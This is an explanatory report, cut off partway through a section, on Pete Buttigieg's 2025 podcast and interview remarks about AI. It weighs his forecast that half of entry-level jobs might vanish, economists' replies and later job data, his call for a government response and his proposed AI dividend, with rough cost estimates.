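# What Pete Buttigieg said about artificial intelligence in his 2025 podcasts and interviews

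## Who is Pete Buttigieg, and where did he talk about AI in 2025?

Pete Buttigieg is an American Democratic politician. He served two terms as mayor of South Bend, Indiana, where he grew up, ran for president in 2020, and was US secretary of transportation under Joe Biden from 2021 to January 2025. He is a Rhodes Scholar and a Navy veteran who served in Afghanistan. He lives in Michigan. In 2025 he thought hard about running for office there and decided against it, as he said in Michigan Public's *Pete Buttigieg on the Democratic Party, AI, and his political future* (2025). He has left open whether he will run for president in 2028. Asked in September 2025, he said "I don't know", and in a 2026 interview, Harvard Political Review's *The New American Era*, he said he was focused on the campaigns already under way. By August 2026 he was still out of office, and the blurb for The Diary Of CEO's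 *Secretary Pete Buttigieg* (2026) called him one of the frontrunners for the Democratic nomination.

Buttigieg was a guest on other people's shows for much of 2025. In several interviews, he warned that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon disrupt work across the economy and that American politics was "underreacting". He made the same case in a 24 June essay, *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*, which is in his online archive (Buttigieg, 2025).

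His tone had been lighter in early 2024, when as secretary he told students at Carnegie Mellon University that AI could help with emails and other administrative tasks, and said driverless cars might let cities remove some parking spots. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Artificial Intelligence is here to stay*, he asked who in the audience was on "team hopeful". More than half raised their hands, and he replied, "I hope you're right."

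### Why he went on long podcasts

Democrats did badly with young men in 2024. The Advocate's *Pete Buttigieg enters the manosphere in marathon Flagrant podcast appearance* cites AP VoteCast, a voter survey in which 56 percent of young men backed Donald Trump, compared with 40 percent of young women. Podcasts seemed to be part of the reason. NPR's *Pete Buttigieg warns Democrats can't go back to status quo* describes an "enormous number" of podcast appearances as part of the winning Republican strategy, but does not estimate how many votes they changed.

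In April 2025, Buttigieg went on *Flagrant*, a comedy podcast that had hosted Trump during the campaign. Journalists often place the show in the "manosphere", a loose label for online shows and forums made by and for men, often critical of feminism. In *Why I Sat Down for a Two-Hour Podcast That Recently Hosted Trump*, published the day the episode came out, Buttigieg described an almost all-male audience, sceptical of anything "woke" and not inclined to give his party the benefit of the doubt. "That's the point," he wrote. The hosts had told him they had trouble getting progressives as guests. He did not expect one appearance to win over every viewer.

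He gave a fuller defence of the format in September, at a live taping of Swisher's podcast at the University of Michigan, whose Ford School published the transcript as *Pete Buttigieg & Kara Swisher* (2025). He argued that reciting talking points for three hours "is just not possible". Political consultants therefore tell candidates to avoid these shows, because a guest is bound to make a mistake in that time. Buttigieg agrees about the risk but thinks candidates should go on anyway. He thinks people listen precisely because the length shows what a guest is like, "good, bad or indifferent".

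For a related reason, he thought it pointless for Democrats to build a left-wing version of Joe Rogan, who hosts a very popular interview podcast. He said Rogan's listeners do not think of Rogan as belonging to the right. He then asked on air for Rogan to invite him onto the show. He assumes that audiences act in good faith, but does not take it for granted that a network or host does. He had briefly had his own show in 2020 and now found it more efficient "to just go on everybody else's".

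The young voters Buttigieg wanted to reach may already have been shifting. Swisher interrupted the discussion of them to point out that the 2024 numbers had since changed "pretty dramatically". Buttigieg said that many young Trump voters were not committed conservatives. In his view, they had watched the whole system fail them economically and wanted somebody who looked likely to burn it down.

Buttigieg also criticized podcasts as a source of news. Mediaite's *Buttigieg Calls Out ‘Societal Problem’ of Getting Your News* reports that he complained on the podcast *Flagrant* about people relying on "some dude on the internet". At the 2025 Texas Tribune Festival, according to the student newspaper LASA Liberator, he said that the South Bend Tribune and even Fox News would correct a proven error, but many of the podcasts that have replaced them would not.

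His point about talking points also holds less well for AI than for other subjects, at least judging by his printed remarks. He told NPR in July 2025 that AI could either bring a shorter working week and more money in people's pockets, or put more wealth and power into fewer hands. He described the same two outcomes to the Harvard Political Review the next year, in nearly the same words.

### The appearances

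Twelve of Buttigieg's 2025 appearances are relevant to this report. Most are long-form interviews, which run from about half an hour to three hours and which shows publish largely uncut. The other two are a cable news interview and a festival session.

Podcast listings and the hosts' own websites settle most of the dates, among them those of Mo News' *Pete Buttigieg’s Warning For His Own Party* (2025), Pod Save America's *Pete Buttigieg Thinks Democrats Can't Go Back* (2025), The New York Times (2025) and All-In's *Pete Buttigieg* (2025). A few need more work:

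- *Flagrant*: Mediaite has the episode airing on a Wednesday, which fits 23 April.
- MSNBC: a photo caption in TheWrap's *Pete Buttigieg Assures Jen Psaki That Trump ‘Can, In Fact, Be Stopped’* (2025) has 7 May, but the article under it refers to Tuesday's episode. The Advocate places the interview on the show's opening night, and Poynter (2025), writing on Monday 5 May, expected that opening on the Tuesday. That makes it 6 May.
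- The Ink: the newsletter's post, The Ink's *Live from Iowa…Pete Buttigieg!*, matches a conversation of 13 May in Buttigieg's own archive.
- 5CAST: the official feed of 5CAST, the interview show of the video journalist Andrew Callaghan, has no dates. The episode sits between one with the last person to debate Charlie Kirk, the activist killed in September, and one about the Gaza ceasefire, so it belongs to the autumn.
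- Texas Tribune Festival: the day is unconfirmed.

In the last column of the table, "description" and "summary" mean the host's own blurb, with no transcript behind it.

| Date in 2025 | Show and host | Length | How much concerned AI | Basis for his words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Flagrant; Andrew Schulz and Akaash Singh | Nearly 3 hours | One chapter of about 6 minutes | Press reports; a machine-made digest |
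| 6 May | The Briefing (MSNBC); Jen Psaki | Not stated | A joke about the education secretary | Press reports |
| 13 May | The Ink; Anand Giridharadas | 48:32 | A mention near the end | Summary |
| 25 July | Mo News; Mosheh Oinounou | Not stated | One topic among many | Description |
| 28 July | NPR; Steve Inskeep | Not stated | One passage with three questions | Broadcast transcript; host's edited text |
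| 10 August | Pod Save America; Jon Favreau | 1:15:41, part of it without him | Absent from the description | Description; transcript on request |
| Taped the week before 20 August | It's Just Politics (Michigan Public); Zoe Clark and Rick Pluta | Not stated | One of three topics in the description | Quotations chosen by the station |
| Taped 17 September | On with Kara Swisher (Ford School) | 1:31:11 | One passing mention by him | Full transcript |
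| 14 October | The Opinions (The New York Times); David Leonhardt | 38 minutes | Part of the description | Description; the Times has a transcript |
| Autumn, day unconfirmed | 5CAST; Andrew Callaghan | Not stated | First topic in the description | Description |
| 30 October | All-In; Chamath Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis | Over an hour | One chapter of about 7 minutes | Chapter list |
| Day unconfirmed | Texas Tribune Festival; Jeffrey Goldberg | Not stated | Nothing reported | Student press report |

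The list is not complete. Buttigieg's archive also has five shorter conversations between May and August, with the former prosecutor Preet Bharara, the historian Heather Cox Richardson and others. They total about two hours and forty minutes, and none has AI in its title or subtitle.

### How much time AI got

AI took up little of Buttigieg's interview time where it can be measured. The chapter list for Flagrant's *Pete Buttigieg on Trump Tariffs, Taxing Billionaires, and Republican Gays* starts with the television series *The White Lotus* and includes tariffs, tax, coming out and fatherhood. AI first appears in the list at 2:34:53, in a chapter on how to keep the United States at number one. That chapter lasts just over six minutes, less than 4 percent of the episode. Chapter titles are only a rough guide, however. Buttigieg also suggested on the show that citizens be paid a dividend from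 the wealth that AI creates, and he may have done so during the long discussions of tax and inequality.

*All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, spent a larger share of its episode on AI. The chapter on self-driving, automation and job loss runs from 54:07 to 1:01:19, a little over seven minutes, or at most 12 percent of the episode. It came after taxes, government spending, identity politics, immigration, the Biden years and a question about NASA.

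AI came up surprisingly little in the Swisher taping, given that Swisher has covered the technology industry for decades. Her questions about technology dealt with social media and the industry's turn towards Trump, not AI. Buttigieg mentioned AI once, about an hour and 27 minutes in, when asked how he keeps his spirits up. He didn't discuss jobs, but imagined future generations looking back on a time when social media and AI were shaking "the foundations of knowledge and access to the truth".

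The NPR interview has Buttigieg's most substantial comments on AI for which there is a reliable text. He raised the subject himself while warning his party against refighting the last campaign. His side of the exchange is a little over 500 words in the version that the host, Inskeep, published, or perhaps three to four minutes of speech. In *Pete Buttigieg has a warning about AI*, Inskeep called the AI warning "less noticed" than the rest of the interview. NPR's own write-up supports that description, since none of the four key points it lists is about AI.

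AI seems to have become a more prominent topic in Buttigieg's interviews over the year. In the spring it came up late or as a joke. From July onwards it appears in the descriptions of *Mo News*, *It's Just Politics*, the Times podcast and *5CAST*, and it has its own chapter on *All-In*. The June essay may have prompted hosts to ask about it, or they may have been following the news. There are exceptions to the pattern (Swisher, *Pod Save America*, the Texas festival), and producers write descriptions to attract listeners, so a mention of AI doesn't show how much time was spent on it.

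### How far to trust the quotations

The University of Michigan published a full transcript of the Swisher conversation, but it contains errors. It has "Mark Schumer" for Chuck Schumer, "Zoran Mambami" for Zohran Mamdani, and "den's in disarray" where Buttigieg must have said "Dems in disarray". None of these errors affects the remark about AI.

There are two texts of the NPR interview. One is Inskeep's, which he edited slightly for length and clarity. The other is the transcript of a clip that the network replayed a week later, in NPR's *An AI expert on the future of our workforce* (2025). The clip is the better guide to individual words. For example, it has "trade and automation" where Inskeep's text has "trade in automation". Inskeep's text is the one to use for how sure Buttigieg was, because the clip leaves out a condition. In Inskeep's version, Buttigieg says "if that happens as quickly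 as it might happen" before making his comparison with the car-industry jobs lost in the 1990s. The clip goes straight to the comparison, so listeners heard a firmer forecast than the one he gave.

Michigan Public published its own quotation of Buttigieg from the Traverse City event. The wording has the station's authority, but an ellipsis in the middle omits an unknown amount of what he said.

Machine transcripts are less reliable. One automated digest of Flagrant quotes Buttigieg as saying that "AI is transforming everything", which sounds like him, but the same page has him calling limits on power "the whole point of a cut", presumably a garbled "country". Reason (2026) labelled the transcript of its own interview with him as AI-generated and told readers to check every quotation against the audio. The same caution applies to any wording from *All-In*, whose listing has chapter times but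 no transcript.

The remaining AI quotations come from press reports. The Advocate reported Buttigieg's dividend remark on *Flagrant*. Mediaite's *Pete Buttigieg Roasts Trump Education Secretary’s AI-‘A1’ Confusion* reported his MSNBC joke about an education secretary who had said "A1" instead of "AI". Political Wire (2025) also has the quotation but credits Mediaite, so the two count as one report.

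## How soon did he expect AI to change work, and how many jobs did he think were at risk?

Buttigieg made his most specific prediction about jobs on NPR on 28 July 2025. He told Inskeep that whole categories of work were at stake, "not in 30 or 40 years, but in three or four", and that by then "half of the entry level jobs might not be there". That would be between July 2028 and July 2029.

He said "might" and put an "if" before his comparison with the car industry. He gave no probability and did not say which jobs he counted as entry-level. He also did not say whether a job that is "not there" had been cut or was never advertised. A firm that stops recruiting juniors removes entry-level jobs without dismissing anyone, so a version of the forecast could come true while unemployment stayed low.

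Buttigieg was vaguer about timing in his June 2025 essay, where he wrote that some of AI's opportunities and challenges were likely to arrive "in the next three to five years". He added that daily life would change in less time than a student takes to finish high school, or about four years. He gave no figure there for jobs at risk.

By the end of October, when he appeared on *All-In*, he was avoiding forecasts. The host Jason Calacanis brought up job cuts at Amazon and UPS and asked whether the country had a serious problem. Buttigieg said he was "seriously concerned" and that the change was big, fast and accelerating, but he did not want to get into "prediction games about which things will happen in which order". (The wording comes from an unedited machine transcript.) He did not repeat or withdraw the NPR figure.

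### Dario Amodei's forecast

The NPR forecast closely resembles one that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made two months earlier. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that within one to five years AI might eliminate half of all white-collar jobs at entry level, and that the unemployment rate could reach 10 to 20 percent.

Buttigieg's estimate of three or four years falls within that range. He gave no unemployment rate and left out "white-collar", so his half, taken literally, would include jobs in shops, kitchens and warehouses, where a chatbot can do much less of the work. He probably meant mainly office jobs, since his examples on *All-In* were law, software and radiology.

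He may have got the figure from Amodei, but there is no direct evidence of this. He gave no source for it on NPR, and he did not name Amodei there or in the essay. In late June he wrote that he had spent "the last few weeks" studying AI and the people working on it, and those weeks came just after Amodei's Axios interview. Both men also worried about the concentration of wealth. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create.

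According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, Amodei softened his own position in May 2026 by invoking the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something cheaper to use can increase total demand for it. He argued that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and get far more done. A month later, he again warned that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

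### The comparison with the Midwest

Buttigieg grew up in northern Indiana, where many companies supplied the car industry. On NPR he recalled trade and automation taking away "a lot of the auto jobs in the nineties", and said AI would be like that but "ten times, maybe 100 times more disruptive".

If he meant a number of lost jobs, the range is too wide to be very useful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, cites official figures for September 2026 in which 1.6 million layoffs equal 1 percent of payrolls, so the United States has about 160 million payroll jobs. If the car industry originally lost 100,000 jobs, ten times that is 1 million, or 0.6 percent of payroll jobs, and a hundred times is 10 million, or about 6 percent. If it lost half a million, the same multipliers give 5 million and 50 million, the latter almost a third of all payroll jobs.

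Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers over the whole transition, or roughly 14 million people on today's payrolls. If a loss of more than about 144,000 jobs were repeated a hundred times, the total would exceed his estimate.

Buttigieg probably meant the multiplier as a figure of speech for breadth and speed, not as a count. He said AI would be more disruptive because the change was "happening on a more widespread basis" and more quickly, and neither reason depends on a total. Workers in a shrinking industry can look for jobs in another, but that is harder if many industries cut back at once, and a fast change leaves less time to retrain or move.

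His dates for the loss of manufacturing jobs are imprecise. American manufacturing employment held roughly steady for most of the 1990s and fell steeply after 2000, although some towns and plants had lost jobs earlier. He seems to have named more than one period on *All-In*, but the dates are garbled in the transcript.

He also changed his emphasis between the two interviews, naming trade and automation together on NPR but saying on *All-In* that "the truth is mostly automation". Economists have argued for years about how to divide the blame for lost factory jobs, so his claim is defensible but not settled. The cause matters for the comparison with AI, which is a form of automation. The more of the damage imports did, the less we can learn from the Midwest about what machines do to a workforce.

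### Identity and belonging

On *All-In*, Buttigieg argued that people who lose their jobs can lose their sense of identity and belonging as well as their pay. He recalled people in Indiana being told not to worry, because the economic pie would grow so much that everyone would be better off. The pie did grow, he said, but not everyone was better off. Some workers retrained and found jobs in a growing field. They had an income again, but the new job "wasn't who they thought they were". He traced the populism and nationalism of the Trump years in large part to that loss.

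He thought the same loss could be worse for office workers because, in his experience, people in law or software depend on their occupation for their sense of identity even more than car workers or electricians do. He said this thought "really haunts" him.

He offered no evidence for this beyond the people he knows. Someone who has spent years qualifying for a profession would plausibly feel its loss keenly, but a factory job can also tie a person to a union, a town and a family tradition. The political claim is harder to establish because lost income, lost status and a town's decline tend to happen together. If he is right, retraining can succeed by every economic measure and still leave people aggrieved.

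### Replies from economists and the White House

On 5 August 2025, NPR played a clip of Buttigieg's forecast, and Inskeep asked the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson whether Buttigieg was right to raise the concern. "Yeah, he's spot on," Brynjolfsson said, because the technology was advancing enormously while very little attention was going to how the economy could adapt. His answer supports the concern but not the number, since NPR did not ask him whether half of entry-level jobs would go. The clip also left out the "if" that made Buttigieg's forecast conditional.

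Brynjolfsson added that new jobs were appearing as others disappeared. He saw early effects in software engineering and call centres, especially in entry-level jobs. He called the Midwest "a very apt analogy", mainly as a warning about policy. The country had compensated people badly for the effects of trade, he said, and many of them "got left behind".

Brynjolfsson's first remedy was retraining, particularly in management and in dealing with other people. Inskeep was sceptical. He said retraining programmes in the industrial Midwest had sounded good but "didn't really help people very much", and that the stress on education may have just raised its price. Brynjolfsson conceded that retraining was hard, but said that educated workers still earn more and that retraining often means moving into a new industry. Buttigieg's point about identity raises a further problem, since the people he described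 on *All-In* had already moved into a new industry.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took the opposite view that same month. "Apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself," he wrote in a post reported by Lichtenberg (2025) in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches people at most tasks.) Sacks argued that people have to give a model context, prompt it heavily and check its output repeatedly before a business gets much value from it. He expected workers to lose out to people who used AI better.

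Sacks is a technology investor and a regular host of *All-In*, but was not one of the two who interviewed Buttigieg. His argument depends on how much supervision AI models needed in 2025, so it weakens as newer models need less.

Other sceptics rely more on how workplaces operate. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun grows, because AI takes over some core tasks and people spend more time supervising and checking. The labour economist Guy Berger expects serious upheaval within occupations, but spread over "years and probably decades". In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment. Even if he is right, beginners could still have a bad few years, which is closer to what Buttigieg predicted.

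### The job figures by late 2026

More than a year after the NPR interview, there was no wave of layoffs. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November 2026, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest in the series' history. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, put that month's unemployment rate at 4.03 percent, the lowest since January 2025, although payrolls shrank by 6,000.

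Things look worse for young workers, and the most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson's own group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks, and compared employment in these groups at different ages.

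Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it rose by about 10 percent. The headline result is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups (an index of 89 compared with 110). Only part of that gap is an actual fall in jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6 percent.

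On the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, the month of the NPR interview. The headline figures in the first versions of the study, 13 and 16 percent, came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not directly comparable with the 19 percent figure.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving or losing jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly to help with their own work. That pattern suggests AI is a cause, as does the gap's continued widening long after interest rates had peaked.

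Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of it emerged before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which over-represents big firms, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the update, that the estimates adjusted for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

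Other researchers put more weight on those doubts. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet think rising interest rates fit the timing better. But SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other American and British studies that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

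Several teams have found little or no effect in broader data:

- In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings reported on the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes a labour market that was broadly stable. One of the researchers, Molly Kinder, said in Brookings' *Are students and workers ready for AI?* (2025) that the youngest workers were a possible exception. Yale's update of October 2026 again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.
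- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Unemployment in this group is always higher in summer, by nearly two percentage points, so they compared it with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not change the result.
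- Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with the company's model Claude, compared with less exposed workers. McCrory did see softer hiring of the young in exposed roles. His findings sit awkwardly with the forecast of his own chief executive.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one in an occupation less exposed to AI lowers the count of young programmers in the payroll data but isn't counted as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore evidence against a general jobs crisis for graduates, but it does not rule out that some entry-level jobs are disappearing.

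Job advertisements also suggest a modest change. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed across the wider economy. The analysts also estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued, but they warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

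None of these figures is close to half. The Stanford gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months. At that rate, it would reach about 28 percent in July 2028 and 32 or 33 percent a year later, and only for young people in the more exposed occupations. Buttigieg's forecast would require a sharp acceleration, which he said he expected.

The slump in hiring also differs from what he remembered in Indiana, where people lost jobs they had built their lives around. So far, AI seems mostly to be affecting people who have not started their careers yet and have no occupational identity to lose. They may be just as angry, but his account of populism does not cover them.

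Goldman's economists think the layoffs are delayed. For 2027, they expect one more year of low hiring and low firing "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years". They argue that the full effect may not show until a recession, because routine jobs have tended to disappear in downturns and not return. They do not forecast a recession in 2027, so on their timetable the larger losses would begin in 2028 at the earliest, when Buttigieg's window starts to close.

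## What did he want government to do, and how ready did he think it was?

Buttigieg thought the American government was badly unprepared for AI, and he blamed both parties. He wanted politicians to plan for lost jobs as well as regulate the technology for safety. He suggested only one specific policy for sharing the gains, an AI dividend that would pay all citizens from the wealth AI creates. He justified it by pointing to the public money behind the technology.

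### Why he thought politics was underreacting

In his essay of 24 June 2025, Buttigieg wrote that "we are still profoundly underreacting, and we are dangerously underprepared". He was referring to American society, and especially people in politics and policy, "certainly including the Democratic Party". The essay acknowledged the media attention AI was getting, and a month later on NPR he said there was "a lot of hype", but he complained that the talk had produced very little policy. He wrote that neither the president nor the opposition had made their AI policies clear.

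Buttigieg wanted at least as much "economic and political imagination" as the country had needed for the Great Depression and the Second World War. He thought managing the changes AI brings could soon be the biggest task facing world leaders, and he asked politicians to treat AI more as a matter of everyday life than of technology. But his essay has no proposals and names no law, agency or budget. He wrote that he would have "much more to say about this in the months ahead".

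On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, and the ban never took effect. On 23 July, Trump presented an AI Action Plan (Goldman, 2025) that aimed mainly at faster development, more data centres and American leadership abroad.

So half of the essay's complaint was out of date when NPR broadcast its interview five days later. The president now had a policy, although little of it dealt with workers who might lose their jobs. The essay had also come out a week before the Senate vote without mentioning the ban. That is an odd omission for a piece about political unreadiness, since states were passing AI laws while Congress was not.

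Other observers support the general complaint. Inskeep wrote that in 2022 many lawmakers had called AI the most important issue of their lifetimes and had done little since. Saunders recalls in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that in mid-2025 Washington was discussing whether AI would do something catastrophic and whether America would beat China, while the question of who would share in the gains "barely registered".

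Whether that was too little depends on how much change is coming and how fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They argue that keeping control of AI does not require "drastic policy interventions". Buttigieg used the same two examples in his essay to argue for a much bigger response. Much of his case for urgency depends on his prediction that AI's effects would arrive within about four years, whereas those of earlier technologies had taken generations.

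His dates were a little off. On NPR he said the changes might be bigger and faster than anything "since the 17th century", and added that the Industrial Revolution came before the United States existed. Historians usually date its start to around 1760, so most of it happened after American independence. But it took several generations, which supports his point about speed.

### The "A1" joke

Buttigieg's favourite example of the government's unreadiness for AI was Linda McMahon, Trump's education secretary. On 8 April 2025 (Vilcarino, 2025, *Viral AI Gaffe and Ed. Dept. Cuts*), at an education summit in San Diego, she repeatedly said "A1", the name of a steak sauce, when she meant AI. According to Futurism, she was telling the audience about a school system that would give first graders, or even younger children, "A1 teaching every year".

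On MSNBC on 6 May, Buttigieg said that he loved the sauce but that it was "not one of the most important things confronting humanity right now", whereas AI was. According to Mediaite, he argued that someone who didn't understand this should probably not lead a federal agency. He presented the slip as part of a pattern of incompetence in the cabinet, along with officials sharing classified information in a group chat that included a journalist.

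He seems to have liked the line. The chapter list for his *Flagrant* episode, from two weeks before the MSNBC appearance, includes "A1 not AI," and he mocked McMahon again on NPR in July.

The slip is weak evidence of how ready the government was. It suggests that McMahon had not spent much time around people who discuss AI, which is embarrassing for an official speaking about it in public. But she was praising a plan to teach young children about the technology, so she was hardly ignoring it. How an official pronounces a term is a poor guide to whether her department is competent or has a policy. Buttigieg made the more serious charge in his essay, and he included his own party in it.

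### The argument he made on NPR

Inskeep asked Buttigieg whether the answer was to seize the moment, try to stop everything or regulate AI. "I don't think there's such a thing as stopping it," Buttigieg said, because lots of people were working on more sophisticated software in the United States, China and many other places.

This brief argument has merit. If the United States stopped alone, AI would still advance elsewhere, and American workers might end up competing with foreign companies that used it. But the argument does not show that governments could never stop together, and it does not address the more modest aim of slowing down.

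People who think governments could slow AI point to the hardware. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Large data centres are hard to hide. Governments could therefore agree on limits and check one another's compliance by tracking chips and inspecting sites. StationLM's *The Ezra Klein Show*, a machine-made summary of one episode of that podcast, lists similar ideas: verification systems, chip monitoring and winding down the arms race with China.

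A slowdown faces serious practical objections. China and the United States would have to trust the inspections, smuggled chips could undermine an agreement, and better software lets developers do more with the hardware they already have. These are reasons to expect a slowdown to be difficult and incomplete, but they do not make it impossible. Even a partial delay could be worth something on Buttigieg's own account, because he thought the speed of the change was part of what would make it so disruptive.

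He does not seem to have wanted AI development to slow down, however. On *Flagrant* he treated it as a strategic priority in the competition with China, according to The Advocate, and warned that without investment in education, infrastructure and new technology "we're just scrapping for advantage".

Buttigieg then told Inskeep that safety regulation was important. He did not name a rule he wanted or a harm it should prevent, and Inskeep did not press him.

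His better argument for why safety rules would not be enough was that job displacement is "not a question of how you regulate a piece of technology". A company can use a thoroughly tested, safe AI system and still need fewer employees. A safer system may even replace more people, because employers will trust it with more of their work. He wanted politicians to work out how people could "still thrive when they're going through these disruptions".

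The two kinds of policy overlap more than he suggested. Government can influence how quickly employers replace people, for example by requiring a qualified person to sign off on a medical diagnosis, or by changing the tax code. Saunders describes a 2026 proposal by the policy writers Anton Leicht and Dean Ball to stop taxing workers more heavily than the machines that replace them, and to pay firms to keep hiring and training junior staff. Unlike a payment made after workers are replaced, a hiring subsidy would directly support the entry-level jobs that Buttigieg thought were at risk.

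### Shorter weeks or concentrated wealth

Buttigieg ended his argument on NPR with the choice between a shorter working week and more concentrated wealth. He said the shorter week was "theoretically" possible, but that inequality was already a crisis.

He did not say what would determine the outcome, beyond "the right choices". He gave history as a reason for worry, saying people had heard such promises before, "and often the opposite has happened". In his own commentary, Inskeep explained how this could happen with AI, which could replace employees with technology that very few people control. Money that a firm once paid in wages would then go to the owners of the firm and of the AI model. A shorter week requires something to counter this, such as strong unions, new labour laws or a tax that pays for the lost hours.

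He worried about democracy as well as money. Speaking about inequality in general on *Flagrant*, he said that no republic had "ever survived this level of inequality for long and remained a republic", and he compared billionaires consolidating their power to a president doing the same. The Advocate's report includes no examples to support this sweeping historical claim. It would be hard to test, because there have been few long-lived republics and those that fell usually had several problems at once.

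The weaker version is easier to defend. Rich people can gain political influence through donations, lobbying and media ownership. If AI makes a few of them much richer while ordinary workers lose bargaining power, voters will find it harder to get policies that the rich oppose, including policies for sharing the wealth from AI, which is a good reason to act early.

### The AI dividend

Buttigieg had raised his main idea for sharing that wealth before he wrote the essay. On *Flagrant* in April, he suggested that Americans receive "a dividend" from the value that AI was creating. "Why shouldn't we all get a share?" he asked. The Advocate reported that he justified this claim by pointing to taxpayers' funding of research.

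He explained the idea a little further in his May interview with The Ink. Anand Giridharadas asked whether he supported universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, however it is funded. According to cperegin's short summary, *AI will trigger ‘most profound restructuring of labor and capital’*, Buttigieg was more interested in paying dividends from technologies taxpayers had invested in, such as AI and the internet.

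A dividend differs from a basic income mainly in its justification. Supporters of a basic income usually argue that everyone needs a minimum to live on. Buttigieg argues that the public helped pay for AI and is owed a return, as an early investor would be. A basic income also has to cover a certain standard of living, while a dividend would rise and fall with the wealth AI produces and might pay very little in a bad year. For somebody receiving the same amount every month, though, the two would feel much alike.

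The public paid for much of the groundwork. Federal agencies funded the network that became the internet and decades of university research in computer science. Private investors have paid for most of the recent, very expensive training of large models. They would say that they took the risk, and could add that government already gets a return on its research through ordinary taxes. Buttigieg would need to explain why AI calls for a special payment when other products of public research, including many medicines, do not. The best answer is probably that AI could eliminate the wages through which most people currently share in economic growth.

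The economist Betsey Stevenson justifies a dividend differently. She wants companies to pay people for the use of their data, a case she made on Swisher's podcast a month after Buttigieg's taping, according to Ford School's *On with Kara Swisher*. Capita's *The New Commons* combines her argument with Buttigieg's, citing both public data and publicly supported infrastructure. Because developers train their models on text from all over the world, an argument from data raises the question of whether people in other countries should be paid too. Buttigieg's argument from American taxes more naturally supports paying only Americans.

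#### What it would cost

Buttigieg did not say how large the dividend should be. Suppose it were $1,000 a year for each adult. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the yearly cost would be:

270 million × $1,000 = $270 billion

That is far more than the leading AI company was earning when he proposed the idea. In November 2025, Palihapitiya projected that OpenAI's revenue would reach a rate of $20 billion a year by the end of the year, according to Shortform's *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout* (2025). If OpenAI had given away a full year's revenue at that rate, before paying any expenses, each adult would have received about $74.

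AI companies' revenue has grown a lot since then, but a dividend could take only part of it. A 5 percent levy on revenue would raise $270 billion only if the companies it covered had sales of $5.4 trillion a year. A public fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would need to hold $6.75 trillion to pay out the same amount. A dividend of $1,000 a year would not replace anybody's wages. At $1,000 a month, the amount in a basic-income study that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, the dividend would cost about $3.2 trillion a year.

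A large dividend therefore makes sense only if AI creates far more wealth than it had by 2025, and if government can collect some of that wealth from companies that use AI as well as those that build it. This is consistent with Buttigieg's view that AI would bring enormous change. But his dividend could not help the people who lose their jobs first, when the gains are still small.

#### Who would pay, and who would control the money

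Nor did he say who should pay, or whether people should get cash or shares. These choices matter a lot:

- A fee on AI use would raise money as soon as people used the technology. Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* (2023) proposes one that works somewhat like a sales tax, with the proceeds going only to Americans. Customers would probably bear some of the cost through higher prices.
- A tax on AI companies' stock would fall on their owners. Saunders reports that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a one-time tax of this kind in 2026, with the money going into a public wealth fund.
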